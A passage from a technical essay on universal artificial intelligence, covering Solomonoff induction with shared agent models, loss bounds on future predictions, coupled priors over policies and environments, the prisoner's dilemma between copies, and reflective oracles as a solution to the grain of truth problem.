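None of this would happen under a prior that gave each player's policy a separate universal weight and multiplied the ten weights together. Under that prior, nine players sharing a core would be a coincidence and would provide no evidence about the tenth. Such a coincidence is also unlikely. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) shows that if the solution to a new task is a fresh draw from the universal prior, the chance that it shares more than $k$ bits with past data shrinks in proportion to $2^{-k}$. The paper explains that the universal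 prior is itself simple, so there is nothing to learn about it from past draws. Past cases help only when the process that produces all the cases has some complexity, like the 1,000 bits of the players' core. Solomonoff induction instead weights programs for the whole record, including programs in which one core produces all ten players.

*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) suggests using this effect deliberately, by putting earlier knowledge $z$ in front of the sequence $x$ and predicting with $M(zx)$. When the learner predicts the tenth player, the record of the other nine serves as $z$ without anyone adding it for that purpose.

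### Bounds on the losses still to come

The coin-flip argument took for granted that the leading programs had found the right core. Solomonoff's own theorem can't justify this, because its limit of about $K(\mu)$ on the total doesn't get tighter as the learner sees more. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, proved a bound for a learner that has already seen a history $x$ of length $n$. For every computable measure $\mu$ and every continuation $y$,

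$$\log_2\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{M(y\mid x)}\;\le\; K(\mu\mid x)+K(n)+O(1).$$

The left side is the learner's extra loss on $y$ compared with a predictor that knows $\mu$. The main term on the right is the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has the history. The description only has to cover how the source behaves from now on, so it can omit the settings of the nine players who have left.

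Chernov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a source that shows the same picture forever. A random picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, which is also the older theorem's limit on the number of errors. Yet anyone who has seen the picture once will expect to see it again. The new bound reflects this, because after one picture the source has a very short description ("repeat that"), and the remaining losses are below a constant.

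A planner is harder to copy than a picture, because the record contains only the moves it chose. $K(\mu\mid x)$ is about 70 bits only if a short program can recover the core from those moves. Such a program could try every core of up to 1,000 bits with every combination of settings, allow each a fixed number of steps per move, and keep the one that gives the record the highest probability. This would take impractically long, but $K$ counts only the program's length. The search works only if the nine players met enough different situations. If none of them ever got stuck in a dead end, the record may not show how the core deals with dead ends, and the bits needed to specify that behavior add to the 70.

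Meulemans and colleagues define a related condition. A template has *identifiable subroutines* if some program can work out from the complete machine's behaviour what the plugged-in subroutine does. Their condition is easier to meet because the program can test the machine on any input, whereas the learner has only one record and, in the ten-player game, no influence on which boards come up.

The term $K(n)$ accounts for changes whose timing is hard to predict. Take a source that prints $n$ zeros and then ones forever. After the $n$ zeros, the length of the history gives the moment of the switch, so the history is enough to describe the source and $K(\mu\mid x)$ is tiny. But, as with the earlier run of ones, the learner gives the switch a probability of only about $2^{-K(n)}$. If a new player replaced the old one without warning after 9,000 moves, this term would add at most about 26 bits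 plus a constant. In the example, the ninth change is easy to predict because the eight before it came at intervals of 1,000 moves.

Chernov and colleagues also prove a version that replaces $K(n)$ with $K(d)$, where $d=\log_2\big(M(x)/\mu(x)\big)$, rounded up, measures how atypical the history is. It is large when the true source would hardly ever produce such a history. For typical histories, $K(d)$ doesn't keep growing with $n$. However, this version requires the description of the source to stay valid as the history gets longer, so the description can't rely on the history having a particular length. Atypical histories can mislead the learner. If nine careless players happened to make no mistakes in 9,000 moves, the learner would expect a flawless tenth player and lose extra bits on that player's first few slips.

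These bounds assume that the learner sees each outcome after predicting it. If it only finds out whether its guess was right, each wrong guess may rule out only one possibility, and the number of errors can grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$. Earlier observations help much more in this case, because they can reduce the number of errors to about $2^{K(\mu\mid x)}$. A learner with 10 bits left to find might need a thousand guesses, while one with 1,050 bits left could need about $2^{1050}$, which is infeasible. The smaller terms in the bound are also in the exponent, so even a logarithmic term can make the result much larger.

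### When similar agents don't share code, and the reverse

Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways agents come to resemble each other: by sharing an origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or organisms with the same genes, or by separately arriving at similar solutions to similar problems. The weights in Solomonoff induction don't depend on which happened, because a hypothesis only has to match behaviour. Suppose the tenth player has memorised good moves instead of planning them, but would make the same moves as the planner on every possible board. A program that uses one planner for all ten players still predicts correctly, and it is shorter than one that models the tenth player separately.

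Reusing the planner leads to bad predictions when the tenth player matches it only on the boards seen so far. A separate model of this player takes 1,050 bits, 980 more than using the core. Suppose each model gives its top move a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other three. Whenever the tenth player makes the separate model's top move and the planner's top move is different, the log loss is 4.9 bits for the planner and 0.15 for the separate model. It takes about 206 such moves to make up the 980 bits, and until then the learner gives most of the probability to the wrong move. Often an adjustment that takes few bits, such as a higher carelessness setting, will improve the predictions sooner.

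Even so, expecting the tenth player to be like the others adds little to the total loss in the long run, compared with never expecting it. The bound on future losses still applies, with about 1,050 bits for the unfamiliar player in place of 70. Rathmanner and Hutter note more generally that the bound doesn't assume the future will resemble the past. If the future doesn't resemble the past, $K(\mu\mid x)$ stays close to its original value $K(\mu)$.

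Random mistakes don't make the core longer, because a program can generate them at random, but they do make each move weaker evidence about the core. If players take the best move only six times in ten and otherwise pick one of the other three at random, knowing the planner saves about 0.4 bits per move compared with blind guessing, or 395 bits over one player's 1,000 moves. The planner takes 1,050 bits, so a separate model of any one player would do worse than guessing. Across all ten players the saving is 3,950 bits, while the complete program with a shared core takes 2,300, so the learner can find a planner in the combined record that no single player's moves would justify.

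Noise also means that even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will make errors, so we can't expect the learner to avoid them. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that a version of the method that makes definite guesses makes at most about as many errors as any other predictor, up to additive square-root corrections. If the predictor that knows the true probabilities makes only finitely many errors, so does this version.

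With few agents, the choice of reference machine can affect program length more than sharing a model does. Two players with a 1,000-bit core save 960 bits by sharing it, and the constant for switching to another machine could easily be larger. On a machine with a built-in planner, the core might take only 5 bits, so a 20-bit call to a shared copy would be longer than the core itself. With a hundred players, sharing saves 97,000 bits on the original machine. A constant of a few thousand bits would then make little difference to the total length, though the choice of machine could still determine whether the planner is in the program or in the machine.

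The universal prior favours short programs, whether or not the agents in them are similar. Meulemans and colleagues write that universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions than universes with dissimilar ones, which is true if the agents are equally complex individually, but not in general. A player who follows walls might take 60 bits to describe, and one who goes straight until blocked might take 40. Together they take 100 bits, while two planners with a common core take 1,140. The dissimilar pair therefore starts with $2^{1{,}040}$ times the weight of the similar pair. If the planners predict the moves better by 0.6 bits per move, they need more than 1,700 moves to overtake the simpler pair.

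## When the learner's own policy is one of the shared models

In the ten-player game, the learner only watched. Suppose it instead joins as an eleventh player and plans its moves much as the others did. A program for the whole record could then reuse the 1,000-bit planning core for the learner itself. This reuse can affect the learner's predictions only if the learner's hypotheses describe its own policy.

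### Where the learner keeps its own policy

AIXI's hypotheses don't describe its own policy, so they can share a planner among the other players but never between those players and AIXI.

Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its own future actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that from then on it will behave as this mixture predicts. The history contains the improved actions it has already taken, so the mixture assigns higher probability to such actions, and planning one step ahead can gradually replace planning many steps ahead. But the two mixtures have separate weights. Actions change the weights of policies and percepts change the weights of environments, so Self-AIXI learns nothing about other players from its own behaviour.

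Meulemans and colleagues use a single mixture $\rho$ over universes, which are hypotheses that generate both the learner's actions and its percepts. The mixture supplies a self-model $\rho(a_t\mid h)$ and an environment model $\rho(e_t\mid h,a_t)$. In the main version, the agent plans without the self-model, looking for the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. It still differs from AIXI because each action it takes changes the weights of the universes, and therefore what it expects to see next. The mixture must give every action positive probability, since the environment model would otherwise require dividing by zero.

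Other versions of the agent plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then, like Self-AIXI, rely on the self-model. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps, there is a reference machine and a computable environment for which the agent never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. The proof also covers Self-AIXI and refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic hypothesis classes would cause this failure.

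### How strongly a policy and an environment are coupled

If a universe $\lambda$ gives every history a positive probability, it splits into exactly one policy $\pi$ for the learner and one environment $\nu$. Let $w(\pi)$ be the total prior weight of all universes in which the learner has policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu)$ the total weight of all universes with environment $\nu$. The *degree of functional similarity* is

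$$S(\lambda,w)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

$S$ is zero when the pair has the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent. A prior is *decoupled* if $S$ is zero for every universe, and *coupled* otherwise. With a decoupled prior, the universe learner behaves exactly like a learner with separate mixtures for policies and environments. The average of $S$ over the prior is the Shannon mutual information between policy and environment.

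The name is a little misleading, because the formula measures any statistical link between policy and environment. As Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, a prior could tie each policy to environments full of agents quite unlike it, and $S$ would be large there too. Under the universal prior, the link comes from description length. If we treat the weight of each object as roughly 2 to the minus its shortest description, we get the informal reading

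$$S\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)+\log_2 C.$$

Here $K(\pi)$ is the length of the shortest program for any universe in which the learner has policy $\pi$, and $K(\nu)$ is the corresponding length for the environment $\nu$. The constant $C$ is the total prior weight of the universes under consideration, and it is the same for every pair of $\pi$ and $\nu$. Since $C$ is at most 1, its logarithm is zero or negative. The rest of the formula is the number of bits saved by describing the policy and environment together, as with two players' programs, except that one program is now the learner's own.

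Suppose the learner's policy takes 1,000 bits and the environment takes 1,200, mostly because the environment contains another player with a similar planner. A program for the whole universe takes 1,250 bits, because the environment needs only 250 more given the learner's policy. Then $S\approx 1{,}000+1{,}200-1{,}250=950$ bits, plus $\log_2 C$. If $C$ were about 1/1,000, the constant would subtract about 10 bits, and the policy and environment together would still have about $2^{940}$ times the weight that independence would give them.

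By the usual loss bound, the coupled learner loses at most about 1,250 bits on actions and percepts together in this universe, compared with about 2,200 for a learner with separate mixtures. These are upper limits, so the actual losses can be closer together. Meulemans and colleagues report cases where the coupled and decoupled mixtures make identical predictions even though $S$ is very large for some universes. They also prove that the coupled learner does at least as well on average, but this average is weighted by the coupled prior, so the result doesn't show that coupling helps in the universe the learner is actually in.

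$S$ can't be large for a simple policy. A universe never weighs more than the total weight of its environment, so $w(\lambda)\le w(\nu)$ and therefore $S\le -\log_2 w(\pi)$, which is roughly $K(\pi)$. If the learner follows walls and its policy takes 60 bits, $S$ is at most about 60, even in an environment with a hundred other wall-followers. $S$ also can't fall far below zero under the universal prior, because a program can always contain the policy and the environment side by side, with a few extra bits to connect them.

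### Why the universal prior is always coupled

Theorem 5.36, the main result of Meulemans and colleagues on this subject, shows that for every number $s$ there is a policy and an environment with $S>s$. It holds for every reference machine, every way of encoding programs, and any finite sets of at least two actions and two percepts. They call a prior with this property *unboundedly coupled*. Changing the reference machine changes each weight only by a limited factor, so it shifts $S$ by only a limited amount. The choice of machine might therefore explain a coupling of 20 bits, but it can't explain a coupling without an upper limit.

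A simple example shows why the theorem is plausible. Two players repeat the same pattern of $n$ random moves forever, and each deviates from it at random one time in ten. One player is the learner, and its percepts are the other player's moves. Describing the learner's policy or the environment separately takes about $n$ bits, nearly all of them for the pattern. Describing the two together also takes about $n$ bits, because the pattern has to appear only once. So $S\approx n+n-n=n$, and we can make $n$ as large as we like.

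Meulemans and colleagues sketch an argument of the same form. They take a policy program and an environment program that are nearly identical and both much longer than $s$ bits, and they note that a program joining the two is about as long as either one. Proving this is harder, because the weight of a universe is a sum over all the programs that generate it, and some of these may be very different from the intended one. If the policy had an unexpectedly short description, $w(\pi)$ would be larger and $S$ smaller. This can't happen in the example, because a program for the policy is enough to recover the pattern from the policy's most probable moves, so it can't be much shorter than the pattern. The formal proof uses a specially constructed family in which policy and environment are built on the same computation, and they call this family contrived.

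Theorem 5.42 replaces that family with program templates in general. One template is for policies and the other for environments. Both have the same number of placeholders and are filled with the same subroutines. If both templates have identifiable subroutines, and filling them produces infinitely many universes that give every history positive probability, then $S$ has no upper bound across the resulting pairs.

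Identifiability plays the same role here as recovering the pattern did in the example. It fails for a template that runs two subroutines with yes-or-no answers and outputs only whether they agree. Reversing every answer of both subroutines would leave the output unchanged, so the output doesn't determine either subroutine. The theorem needs infinitely many universes because only finitely many subroutines have descriptions below any given length, so an infinite set of subroutines must include arbitrarily complex ones. Sharing a complex subroutine saves many bits.

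Meulemans and colleagues describe the coupling as a general phenomenon. It is general in that it arises for many templates, but both theorems prove only that strongly coupled pairs exist. They don't show that typical pairs are strongly coupled, or how much of the prior's weight the strongly coupled pairs have. They also give no way to calculate $S$ for a particular pair, and $K$ isn't computable. For example, two chess programs from different companies might have an $S$ of 10 bits or 10,000.

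### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

With a coupled prior, the learner's own action can be evidence about what similar agents are doing at the same moment. The standard test case is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing.

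*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking that action. A player who is certain that the other is an exact copy expects both to make the same choice, which gives it 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. If the copy cooperates with probability $q$, and the player's choice can't change $q$, cooperating gives an expected $2q$ points and defecting gives $1+2q$, so defecting is better by one point whatever $q$ is.

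The calculation is more interesting when the player has to discover that the other is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other runs the same policy and $1-\alpha$ that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects $k$ times in a row against an opponent who also defects. A copy is certain to match the agent's moves, but an unrelated player who has to match $k$ defections does so with probability $m_k$. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is therefore

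$$p_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

With the payoffs above, the evidential agent expects $2p_k-1$ more points from cooperating than from defecting. The chance that an unrelated player cooperates cancels out, so the agent cooperates once the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

For example, let $\alpha$ be 10%. Suppose the prior puts 5% of its weight on policies that always defect in reply to defection, and the rest on policies that behave like coin tosses in the early rounds.

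| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that an unrelated player matches them | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both agents make the same calculation, so both cooperate in the fifth round. This raises each agent's probability that the other is a copy to 79%, and they keep cooperating. In general, the agents eventually cooperate if $\alpha>m_\infty/(1+m_\infty)$, where $m_\infty$ is the prior probability of defecting forever against a defector. Here the threshold is 4.8%. If $\alpha$ were 4%, they would defect forever, because mutual defection could never make an unrelated constant defector unlikely enough.

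Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. However, the copy's weight has to be compared with the combined weight of all the other possible opponents, many of which are simple. Suppose the instruction to reuse the same policy takes 10 bits more than the instruction to introduce a new one. Then $\alpha$ is about 1/1,000. If "always defect" takes 8 bits, $m_\infty$ is at least about 1/256, and the copies never cooperate. Other lengths would give the opposite result, so although a preference for short programs gives the copy a positive weight, the reference machine determines whether that weight is enough for cooperation.

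Coupling isn't necessary for cooperation either. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with AIXI's kind of hypotheses can learn to cooperate in the same game if one of the environments it considers returns the agent's own move as the opponent's. The agent cooperates because it falsely expects its choice to cause the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues think a large weight is harder to justify for this environment than for identical agents. But a program that copies its input is among the shortest there are, so under a universal prior over environments, the false hypothesis may get just as much weight as the true one.

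Once both agents always cooperate, they stop collecting evidence about what would happen if they defected. For the single-round case, Meulemans and colleagues give mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection a probability of $\varepsilon$, then let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. In the limit, the agent is certain to cooperate and still expects only 1 point if it defects. If the remaining $\varepsilon$ went instead to the case where it defects and the other cooperates, it would expect 3 points and prefer to defect. Observing mutual cooperation doesn't show which belief is right, so the case for cooperation depends on what the prior assumes would happen if the agent defected.

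### Actions as evidence or as interventions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, also uses programs that generate both actions and observations, but treats it as an error to learn from one's own actions. On this view, an action is an *intervention*: the agent sets it from outside the hypothesis, so it is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. The two update rules differ by one factor per turn:

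$$\text{evidential: } w(\lambda\mid h)\propto w(\lambda)\prod_k \lambda(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\lambda(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k),$$

$$\text{interventional: } w(\lambda\mid h)\propto w(\lambda)\prod_k \lambda(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k).$$

Ortega's agent chooses its actions at random instead of maximising reward. The probability of each action is an average of the probabilities its hypotheses give that action, weighted by how well each hypothesis has predicted the observations so far. Observations can therefore change the agent's beliefs about how it should act, but its actions alone can't change its beliefs about the world.

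| Learner | What its hypotheses generate | Do its actions change its beliefs about the environment? | Do its percepts change its beliefs about its own policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | No | It has no such beliefs |
| Self-AIXI | Actions and percepts, in separate mixtures | No | No |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Whole universes | Yes | Yes |
| Ortega | Whole interaction histories | No | Yes |

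A variation on the ten-player game shows the error Ortega has in mind. On each new board, either the red or the blue prizes are worthless. Someone tells each of the ten players which colour is good, and they go for that colour nine times in ten. The learner then joins without being told. The shortest program uses one model for all eleven players, so it describes the learner as informed too. If the learner now heads for red on a whim, the evidential rule raises the learner's probability that red is good from 50% to 90%, even though the learner has no new information about the board. The interventional rule leaves the probability at 50%.

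The evidential learner can recover if it sees what each prize is worth. Its colour is the good one only half the time, but the shared model predicts nine times in ten. A program that treats the learner as uninformed gains on the shared model by about 0.74 bits per board on average. If this exception takes 20 extra bits of code, the program catches up after about 27 boards. If the learner never finds out what its prizes are worth, the mistaken belief can last.

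The interventional rule has the opposite weakness. An agent using it is never misled by an imaginary link between its choices and the world, but in the game between copies it also can't discover a real one. Because it doesn't count its own moves as evidence, it can't learn which policy it is running, so it gets no evidence from the other player's moves matching its own. In the example with $\alpha=10\%$, the other player's moves are equally probable whether that player is a copy or an independent draw, so the probability of a copy stays at 10% even after a thousand identical moves.

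Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and because it suits today's predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that an action really is evidence. The better defence is that the action comes from a particular program, and if another agent runs the same program, the two outputs are related. This holds for the copies but not for the uninformed eleventh player, whose choice of red has no connection with the information the others received. The evidential rule therefore works well only if the learner gives enough weight to hypotheses that correctly describe how it chooses.

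### When the actions come from outside the hypotheses

The obvious way to build an evidential learner is to apply ordinary Solomonoff induction to the combined sequence of actions and percepts, then plan with the resulting predictions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this agent *joint AIXI*. Its mixture contains only lower semicomputable hypotheses, but its planning isn't lower semicomputable, so no hypothesis is guaranteed to describe its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

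Wyeth and Hutter use what they call the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs a bit and the environment returns the same bit as the reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never settles on predicting the reward correctly. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards, given the actions, shrinks to zero over time. The action sequence must be uncomputable, since otherwise some program would generate the entire history and the usual convergence theorem would apply. AIXI's own mixture, by contrast, learns the same environment whatever the actions are.

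The loss bound doesn't rule this out, because for a joint mixture it limits the total loss on actions and percepts. In one hypothesis in the mixture, each action is a fair coin toss and the reward copies the action. Over $t$ rounds this hypothesis loses exactly $t$ bits, all on the actions, so the mixture loses at most $t$ bits plus a constant. If the mixture predicts the actions better than this hypothesis does and loses only $0.9t$ bits on them, the bound still allows it to lose $0.1t$ bits on the rewards. AIXI's bound applies to the percepts alone, so losses on them can't build up in this way.

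Rescaling the joint mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one repairs part of the problem. The mixture then learns every deterministic environment in which the interaction continues forever, even against adversarial actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The proofs show that the usual guarantee is missing, but Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the failure would ever occur in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce one of the bad sequences.

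Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that avoids this failure. It keeps the joint hypotheses but changes their weights only when percepts arrive, which is Ortega's way of updating applied to a somewhat larger class of hypotheses. This mixture dominates AIXI's own mixture, so it learns to predict the copied reward for every sequence of actions, including uncomputable ones. But a learner using this interventional rule still can't recognise the copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

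Meulemans and colleagues keep the evidential rule and change the class of hypotheses. They argue that joint AIXI fails because its hypotheses don't include its own policy. If the true universe, including the learner, has positive weight, the learner's actions are no longer adversarial, and its predictions of both actions and percepts converge. This requires a class of hypotheses that can represent an agent that plans with a mixture over that same class. Ordinary programs can't represent such an agent.

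## Agents as powerful as the learner

Solomonoff induction eventually predicts any opponent whose behaviour some program can reproduce. It can fail against an opponent that does the same calculations as the learner, because no program can finish those calculations.

### An opponent that does the opposite

A learner uses Solomonoff's predictor $M$ to guess another player's bits one at a time. The other player always outputs the bit with the lower probability under $M$, or 0 if there is a tie. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so the output bit never has a probability above one half. After $n$ bits, the resulting sequence $z$ therefore has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ under $M$.

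Suppose some program prints $z$. By dominance, $M$ gives every initial stretch of $z$, however long, at least the program's weight $w$. But $2^{-n}$ falls below $w$ once $n$ is large enough, so no program prints $z$. The opponent's rule makes the learner's best guess wrong every time, and although the rule can be stated in one sentence, no computer can follow it. Logicians call this kind of construction a *diagonal argument*.

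A computer can't follow the rule because it can't finish comparing $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. It can only compute increasing lower bounds on each, and however long one bound has been ahead, the other may still overtake it.

Against this opponent, the learner loses every bet it places on the bit it considers more likely, but its probabilities approach those of a fair coin toss. A hypothesis that assigns probability one half to every bit loses exactly $n$ bits on the first $n$ bits of $z$, so by the loss bound $M$ loses at most $n$ bits plus a constant. $M$ also loses at least one bit at every step. The total excess over one bit per step is therefore finite, so the excess at each step shrinks to zero and $M$'s probability for the bit that appears approaches one half.

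Any computable predictor gets every guess wrong on some computable sequence, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. $M$ learns such sequences, but only because it is uncomputable, which also means that no program can produce the sequence that contradicts $M$'s own guesses. Leike and colleagues say that a Bayesian agent typically has to be more powerful than its environment.

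This is consistent with $M$ being one of the hypotheses in its own mixture, because the mixture contains the joint probability $M(x)$, which a program can approximate from below. A player that reacts to a history needs the conditional probability $M(xb)/M(x)$. As the approximation improves, the estimates of the numerator and denominator both grow, so their ratio can rise or fall. If the estimates start at 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 when the denominator rises to 0.25, then rises to 0.8 if the numerator reaches 0.20. Leike and colleagues note that some lower semicomputable semimeasures have conditional probabilities that aren't lower semicomputable. A program with access to coin flips can therefore write a whole sequence with $M$'s probabilities, but a player that has to continue a history partly written by others, or choose its actions by comparing conditional predictions,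 may match no program. AIXI is such a player, and so is the universe learner of Meulemans and colleagues when its hypotheses are ordinary programs.

### The grain of truth problem

This difficulty also arises in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player has a prior over the others' policies and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the policies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior has a grain of truth, the players eventually behave almost as they would in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing policy alone. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by doing so.

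Their theorem assumes a grain of truth but doesn't provide a way to find one. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies such that a player with a prior over the class has a best response inside the class. If a player uses a best response outside the class, the other players' priors may give no weight to what that player does.

If a class contains only one equilibrium policy for each player, the players have nothing to learn. Including every possible policy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them positive weight.

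The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a small class of policies that contains its own best responses. Policy $g_t$ cooperates until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defects forever. Policy $g_\infty$ defects only if the other player does so first. Once either player has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon. Whatever the prior, this best response is itself one of the policies $g_t$. Two such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

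Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this class. As in the game between copies, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose one player has just defected because it wrongly expected the other to do the same. The other player may now defect forever, or it may play tit-for-tat and cooperate again once the first player does. The first player could cooperate for two rounds to find out. Compared with defecting forever, it loses 1 point in each of those rounds if the other player always defects. If the other player plays tit-for-tat, it loses 1 point in the first round and gains 1 point in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying cooperation is better than defecting forever if the chance of tit-for-tat is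 above 19%.

No policy in the class defects first and then tries to make peace, so we have to add one. The other player then has to consider opponents that do this, which may change its own best response and call for another addition. Each further addition can have the same effect.

Several impossibility results suggested that this loop has no end. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for games such as matching pennies, no class of policies can have all of these properties:

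- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- For every policy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic one whose every move the first policy makes with at least some fixed probability.
- Every player has a nearly best response in the class.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different result about games in which small random real numbers perturb the payoffs. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. After a random perturbation, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so the players don't randomise. If they could also predict each other, one of them would exploit the other's move. Foster and Young conclude that for almost all perturbations, the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to an equilibrium.

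### How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

The solution came from the *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. The best-known one determines whether a given program halts. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

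A query consists of a program $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. The question is whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Suppose first that $T$ always outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed chance of yes.

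Some programs run forever without any output. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and never finishes with probability 0.2. The oracle then has a cutoff $q$ somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and it answers every query about $T$ as if $T$ output 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, and the definition allows any division.

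The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering randomly when the probability equals the threshold. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let $r$ be the chance of a yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ were above one half, the oracle would always have to say yes, giving $r=1$ and $1-r=0$, a contradiction. If $1-r$ were below one half, the oracle would always have to say no, giving $r=0$ and $1-r=1$, also a contradiction. So $r=1/2$. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives $r=0.7$.

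A consistent $r$ exists even if the program asks a thousand times and does the opposite of the majority answer. Its probability of outputting 1 is still a continuous function of $r$ that falls from 1 to 0, so it equals one half for some $r$. An oracle limited to definite answers would allow only $r=0$ and $r=1$, and neither is consistent.

The existence proof applies this reasoning to all queries at once. Any assignment of yes-probabilities to all possible queries determines how every program behaves, which in turn determines the set of assignments the rules permit. This set is never empty, and it has no gaps because the rules allow every probability from 0 to 1 at an exact tie. Under these conditions, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own permitted set, and that assignment is a reflective oracle. Economists use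 the finite-dimensional theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues construct one with a search. At stage $k$, the search fills in answers for the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It checks them by running the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, and it goes back to an earlier stage if no consistent extension exists. Each stage has finitely many options and a true oracle exists, so the search revises each answer only finitely many times. This makes the oracle *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses when they are close.

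A reflective oracle is therefore weaker than a halting oracle. If it could determine which programs halt, a program could use it to follow the search to its end and find out what the oracle answers about that program. The program could then do the opposite without tossing any coins, so no answer would be consistent.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles in 2015 to define versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Leike and colleagues (2016) and Wyeth and colleagues (2025) built on this to solve the grain of truth problem. The hypotheses are all programs that can toss coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle. The oracle fills in the probability of any missing output. The class includes every computable probability measure and some uncomputable ones. If the oracle is limit-computable, the conditional probabilities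 of every measure in the class are too.

A mixture over this class can belong to the class because the oracle solves the problem with conditional probabilities. A program can find any other program's cutoff $q$ by repeatedly halving an interval, querying the oracle on whether $q$ is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. This gives estimates from both sides, so the error in the denominator of the conditional probability has a known bound. To update its weights, the mixture needs its own probability for the history so far, which it can get by querying the oracle about its own code. This is not circular, because each step needs only the mixture's probabilities for shorter histories.

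Choosing the best action takes one more query. Suppose a player expects a value of $V(\alpha)$ from action α and $V(\beta)$ from action β, both between 0 and 1. Estimates of the values aren't enough, because if the two are equal, no finite precision will reveal the tie. The player instead builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big]$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the player chooses α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are best. The player's policy uses only computation and oracle queries, so it belongs to the class over which the player has its prior. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), draws the consequence that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain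 of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Meulemans and colleagues show that the usual loss bound still holds, so the mixture's total extra loss is at most about the length of the shortest program for the true source, where the program can consult the oracle. An opponent as powerful as the learner may need only a short program made up of a planner, a prior and some oracle queries. Without the oracle, there may be no program for that opponent.

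### Matching pennies

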